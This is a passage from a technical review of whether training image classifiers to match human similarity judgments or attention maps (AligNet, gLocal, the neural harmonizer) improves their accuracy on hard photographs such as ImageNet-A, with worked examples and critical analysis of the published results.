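Chou and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of small images, then used linear probes to test how well the representations separated classes that were not in the training data. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the original classes differed markedly on the new ones. Those with a low effective dimension and low utility did worst, probably because they had discarded information that the original ten classes didn't require.

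The study then examined 20 network designs that the software library PyTorch offers in two versions each. The second version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but the first did better on new datasets in designs where it had the higher dimension and utility.

Yu, Ma and colleagues found that a lower dimension goes with better performance, which seems to contradict this result. But the two studies define dimension differently, one by the nearest neighbours of single images and the other by whole classes, and use it to predict different things. Compact representations may well help with familiar classes and hurt with new ones. ImageNet-A combines familiar classes with unfamiliar photographs, so neither result shows which kind of representation would do better on it.

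A direct test would fit two predictors of ImageNet-A or ObjectNet accuracy to some model families, one based on standard accuracy and the other on similarity to people. It would then compare their errors on families left out of the fitting. The test leaves out whole families because a predictor can do well on a new ResNet just because it was fitted to other ResNets. None of these surveys reports such a test for similarity to people or brains.

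## Experiments that change a model's representations

If resembling people makes a network more robust, training it to resemble people more closely should raise its accuracy on hard photographs. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*. They retrained existing networks with AligNet, a method that uses human similarity judgments, and measured accuracy on ImageNet-A before and after.

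### How AligNet works

The human data come from THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. More than 12,000 people looked at three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, which produced 4.7 million answers. The answers cover few pictures by the standards of network training, so the team used them to adjust one large network, the teacher, and then had the teacher answer the same kind of question about ImageNet pictures. The procedure has four steps:

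1. **Fit the teacher.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, and its own weights stay fixed. The team fits a linear transformation that turns each image's vector x into Wx + b, so that pictures people pair together become more similar. People often disagree about a triplet, so the target is an estimate of how likely people are to choose each pair. A penalty keeps W close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which limits how far the transformation can rearrange the teacher's finer distinctions.
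2. **Choose triplets.** The team sorts ImageNet's training images into 500 clusters by their transformed vectors. Each triplet has two images from one cluster and one from another, and there are 10 million triplets.
3. **Label them.** For every triplet, the teacher gives each of the three pairs a probability of being the most similar. These are called soft labels, because they record how close the decision was as well as the answer.
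4. **Train the students.** Each student network adjusts all its weights to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

The first step raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%. Random guessing would give 33.3%, and the practical maximum is about 66.7% because people disagree with one another.

Suppose a triplet shows an alligator, an iguana and a canoe, and the student treats the alligator and the canoe as most alike because both are on water. Similarities become probabilities by the rule

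pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the similarity of pair i and the temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the most similar pair. AligNet sets τ to 1 for the teacher and 100 for the student. The similarities here are invented.

| Pair | Teacher's similarity | Teacher's probability (p) | Student's similarity | Student's probability (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alligator and iguana | 3 | 0.84 | 200 | 0.24 |
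| Alligator and canoe | 1 | 0.11 | 300 | 0.67 |
| Iguana and canoe | 0 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.09 |

The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p · ln(p/q), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Here the three terms are 1.04, −0.20 and −0.03, so the loss is 0.81. If training moves the student's similarities to 290, 120 and 10, its probabilities become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the loss falls to about 0.005. The student now places the alligator with the iguana. Similarly, a real student placed lizards near some plants and fruits before training and near other animals afterwards.

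### Results on ImageNet-A

The students were vision transformers originally trained on ImageNet's labels, on unlabelled images (DINO and DINOv2), on matching images to text (SigLIP), or on writing captions (CapPa). Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network before and after AligNet. In the main experiments, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every student, by up to 9.5 points, and CapPa's rose 1.6-fold.

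The supplement to the 2024 preprint of the same title by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues reports an average gain of 5.6 percentage points on ImageNet-A, or about 420 more photographs classified correctly. But it also reports that the effect on the shifted ImageNet test sets was negligible or even harmful for SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger model than SigLIP.

AligNet raised average accuracy by 1.8 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on the artistic images in ImageNet-R, but the SigLIP models got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that AligNet gives a network clearer concepts, but that this doesn't help when the corruption or artistic style itself causes the error.

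Ordinary accuracy also rose, by an average of 1.5 points on ReaL, the corrected version of ImageNet's labels. On the steep line that Taori and colleagues fitted above the knee in the ImageNet-A results, a rise of 0.7 points in standard accuracy would account for the whole average gain of 5.6 points. These students had varied training data and may not follow that line. But the study doesn't calculate effective robustness, so AligNet may have made the networks better classifiers in general without making them unusually good at hard photographs.

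### Comparison with other methods

The *Nature* article describes the gains as comparable to those of leading methods designed for robustness. The supporting table combines AligNet's results with scores for other methods from the 55-model study by Liu, Dong and colleagues. All the networks are ViT-B/16 or closely related models, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Standard | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Corrupted images |
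|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 75.7 | 11.3 | 32.8 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial training | 73.4 | 8.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| Masked autoencoder (learns by filling in hidden patches) | 83.6 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 49.4 |
| CLIP | 68.4 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 29.3 |
| Class labels, then AligNet | 77.6 | 15.2 | 40.2 | 72.3 |
| SigLIP, then AligNet | 82.8 | 37.0 | 81.4 | 74.8 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues call AligNet comparable to adversarial training, but adversarial training is a weak baseline for hard photographs because it scores below ordinary training on ImageNet-A. The masked autoencoder and CLIP both score far higher than the label-trained network with AligNet.

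The rows come from two teams, and the last column suggests that they measured some things differently. The label-trained network with AligNet leads the one without it by 38 points on corrupted images, but AligNet's average gain there was 1.8. Nearly all of that lead must come from something else, such as a different starting network or scoring method. The 3.9-point lead on ImageNet-A is also between two separately trained networks, so it isn't AligNet's effect on either of them.

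The table has no ObjectNet score for AligNet. This is a serious gap because a student that imitates an image-text teacher may do better on ImageNet-A just by sharing fewer of ResNet-50's errors. A score on ObjectNet, which is unfiltered, would help distinguish that from a general improvement.

### Human judgments or a stronger teacher

AligNet's students learn from people only through SigLIP, a very capable network trained on a huge collection of captioned web pictures. Copying SigLIP's similarities could improve a smaller network even if nobody had adjusted those similarities to match human answers.

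Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this with a version they call UnAligNet. It skips the first step, so the students learn from the original SigLIP, but the rest of the procedure is the same. The table shows how often, in per cent, each student picks the same odd one out as people on THINGS.

| Student | Before training | After UnAligNet | After AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (class labels) | 34.9 | 47.5 | 60.5 |
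| CapPa | 40.6 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| DINO | 46.8 | 47.9 | 60.6 |
| DINOv2 | 51.2 | 49.5 | 62.1 |
| SigLIP | 43.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 |

Human answers clearly make the students more human-like. They account for about half of the gain for ViT-B and all of it for DINOv2, since the unadjusted teacher made DINOv2 slightly worse.

The benefit for classification is much smaller. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the two versions on one-shot learning, where a linear classifier is trained on one labelled image per class. AligNet beat UnAligNet in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a statistically significant difference. But their results were much closer to each other than to those of the original networks, and the researchers conclude that most of the one-shot gain comes from the teacher and the method of copying it.

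The AligNet paper reports no UnAligNet result for ImageNet-A. Suppose a student scored 15% before training and 24% after AligNet. If it scored 23% after UnAligNet, human judgments would account for one of the nine points gained. If its score stayed at 15% after UnAligNet, they would account for all nine. The published results fit either case, so the reported gain on ImageNet-A is not yet evidence that human judgments improve robustness.

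The differences between students suggest that the gains from AligNet come from the teacher. CLIP, the weaker model, generally gained more than SigLIP, while the stronger SigLIP 2 gained little or nothing on the shifted ImageNet sets. This pattern would be expected if students mainly acquire information from the teacher that they lack. It would also be expected if strong networks have less room to improve, although SigLIP 2's base version is still well short of perfect accuracy on hard photographs.

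Muttenthaler and colleagues do report suggestive evidence that the human part of the data matters. They used AligNet to retrain the teacher network itself, so any improvement couldn't come from a stronger teacher. The network improved consistently on BREEDS, a set of tests in which a classifier learns a broad class from some of its members and has to recognise others, such as poodles after training on Dalmatians. But networks sometimes improve when they learn from their own outputs, so repeating the experiment with UnAligNet would be a useful check. BREEDS also uses ordinary ImageNet photographs and tests whether a network groups related things together, which is close to what the odd-one-out task measures.

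The human data also change similarities within a single class. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked 49 people to rate how similar the content was in 200 pairs of same-class pictures on which AligNet and UnAligNet disagreed most. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with UnAligNet's. UnAligNet seemed to separate some pictures by superficial properties, such as whether they were in colour or black and white. Ignoring such properties might help a model classify hard photographs, but the pairs were extreme cases and the experiment didn't test classification.

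### Similar representations, different accuracy

AligNet also allows a test that doesn't depend on the missing comparison, because it makes the students almost equally similar to people. After AligNet, the label-trained ViT-B and SigLIP agree with people on 60.5% and 62.5% of THINGS triplets, but they score 15.2% and 37.0% on ImageNet-A. If similarity largely determined robustness, these two scores should be about equal, but the models' original training still makes a difference of almost 22 points.

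The team also trained a ViT-B on AligNet's triplets alone, starting from random weights. It agreed with people on THINGS almost as often as the other students did and performed about as well on two of the four BREEDS tests, but it was far behind them on ImageNet-A and the other shifted ImageNet sets. Its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP student of the same size. A network can therefore judge similarity much as people do and still be a poor classifier. Training on similarity can't replace learning to recognise objects, though it might still help networks that have already learned to do so.

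The training procedure also affected the results. Random triplets gave substantially worse one-shot accuracy than triplets drawn from clusters, while triplets drawn using ImageNet's class labels worked as well as those drawn from clusters. Students trained directly on the human THINGS answers had lower one-shot accuracy on ImageNet than the original network in almost every trial. Even on THINGS, they agreed with people less than students trained with AligNet did, probably because 1,854 pictures are few enough for a network to memorise.

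### Changing a representation with a linear transformation

An earlier study shows why the way of increasing similarity matters. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, left the networks' weights alone and fitted a linear transformation to the THINGS answers, as in AligNet's first step. They compared a "naive" version, which only tries to match people, with one called gLocal, which also tries to keep each image's closest neighbours. gLocal minimises

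(1 − α) · L_global + α · L_local + λ · ‖W − cI‖².

L_global is the mismatch with human answers. L_local measures how much the transformation changes each ImageNet picture's similarities to the others, with most weight on its near neighbours. The last term pulls W towards cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. α and λ set the balance between the terms. The results below are percentages for a large CLIP model.

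| Representation | Agreement with people on THINGS | Images that keep their nearest neighbour | Accuracy from five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Naive transformation | 60.1 | 12.2 | 47.6 |
| gLocal | 60.1 | 76.3 | 69.9 |

The two transformations agree with people's judgments equally well, but the naive one lowers accuracy by 20 points while the other raises it by two. People in the THINGS task mostly compared unrelated objects, so their answers reflect broad categories such as animals and food, and contain little information about how to tell two kinds of lizard apart. The naive transformation can therefore destroy these finer distinctions without reducing its agreement with people.

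Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted gLocal to wrong answers, replacing each person's choice with a different object from the triplet. This either changed nothing or made the networks considerably worse, so the benefit doesn't come from fitting just any set of answers. The benefit could still come from the broad categories in the human answers, which a dictionary or ImageNet's class hierarchy could also provide. For networks trained only on ImageNet, gLocal helped on BREEDS but had almost no effect on the other few-shot tests.

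The main tests in this study were learning from a few examples, detecting unusual images, and BREEDS-style shifts. They did not include ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, and a linear transformation would probably do little there if the probe had plenty of training images. A linear probe with weights v gives a transformed image the score

vᵀ(Wx + b) = (Wᵀv)ᵀx + vᵀb,

which is the same as a probe with weights Wᵀv on the original vector. The transformation therefore adds no classifier that wasn't already available. It only makes some classifiers easier to find, which matters most when labelled examples are scarce. AligNet avoids this limit because it changes the weights throughout the network.

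### Training on the parts of a picture that people use

Another approach is to teach a network which parts of a picture matter. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from an online game called ClickMe. Players marked the parts of an object that seemed most useful for recognising it, while a network tried to name the object from those parts alone. The game produced maps of the marked parts for 196,499 ImageNet pictures. Players tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

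Fel and colleagues compared these with maps of how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. They first surveyed 84 networks. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, maps became less human-like as accuracy rose. DenseNet-121 scored highest, at 38%, where 100% means that a network's maps match people's as well as the maps from two groups of people match each other.

Their training method, the *neural harmonizer*, adds a penalty for differences between the two maps:

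loss = λ₁ · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − hᵢ‖ + classification loss + λ₂ · ‖θ‖².

Here gᵢ is the network's map and hᵢ is the human map, both shrunk to the i-th of several sizes so that small errors in where people clicked matter less. Before comparing the maps, the method puts them on a common scale and sets below-average values to zero. The last term penalizes large weights θ. For a vision transformer, agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and standard accuracy improved by about 4%. Three other networks also became more human-like, though accuracy hardly changed for one of them, EfficientNet-B0.

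Fel and colleagues tested their networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but not on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet or corrupted images. The harmonised transformer might do better on ImageNet-A, because it relied much less on background, and cropping away the background there closes up to a third of the gap to human accuracy. But a gain would be hard to interpret. A single map made by averaging everyone's clicks, which mostly highlights the centre, agreed with people better than about half of the 84 networks did. Objects in ImageNet-A also tend to be near the centre, so a focus on the centre could be enough to explain the gain.

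Training the network on plain boxes around each object, as a control, would show whether it needs information about what people find important or only about where the object is. The transformer's internal attention, which determines how much each patch draws on the others, matched the human maps about equally well with and without harmonisation. Fel and colleagues infer that harmonisation mainly changes how the network turns visual information into a decision.

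### Other uses of human judgments

Sundaram and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, fine-tuned networks on human similarity judgments of synthetic images. This improved counting, depth estimation, image retrieval and segmentation. Accuracy on other tasks, including those with medical images and views of 3D environments, mostly held up. The benefit therefore depends on the task, and the results don't cover object recognition in hard photographs.

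*Beginning With You* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used human judgments about triplets of images to set the starting weights of CLIP's image network before training on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures. Zero-shot accuracy improved across 29 classification benchmarks, and on ImageNet the advantage appeared after about 15 passes through the training data. This design uses no stronger network as a teacher, which removes AligNet's main confound. However, the reported gain is for the benchmarks as a group, so it doesn't establish an effect on natural adversarial examples.

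A third line of work changes the network's input. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) reports that removing fine detail from images makes models behave more like people. The paper cites research on the idea that babies' blurry early sight helps their later vision develop. However, there is reason to expect this more human-like behaviour to conflict with accuracy on hard photographs. In Gavrikov and Keuper's survey, networks that could use some fine detail tended to be more accurate. Many objects in ImageNet-A are also small, so a blur leaves less detail in them. If a blur merges details smaller than eight pixels, an object 56 pixels wide, a quarter of a 224-pixel image, keeps about seven distinguishable steps across it, compared with 28 for an object that fills the frame.
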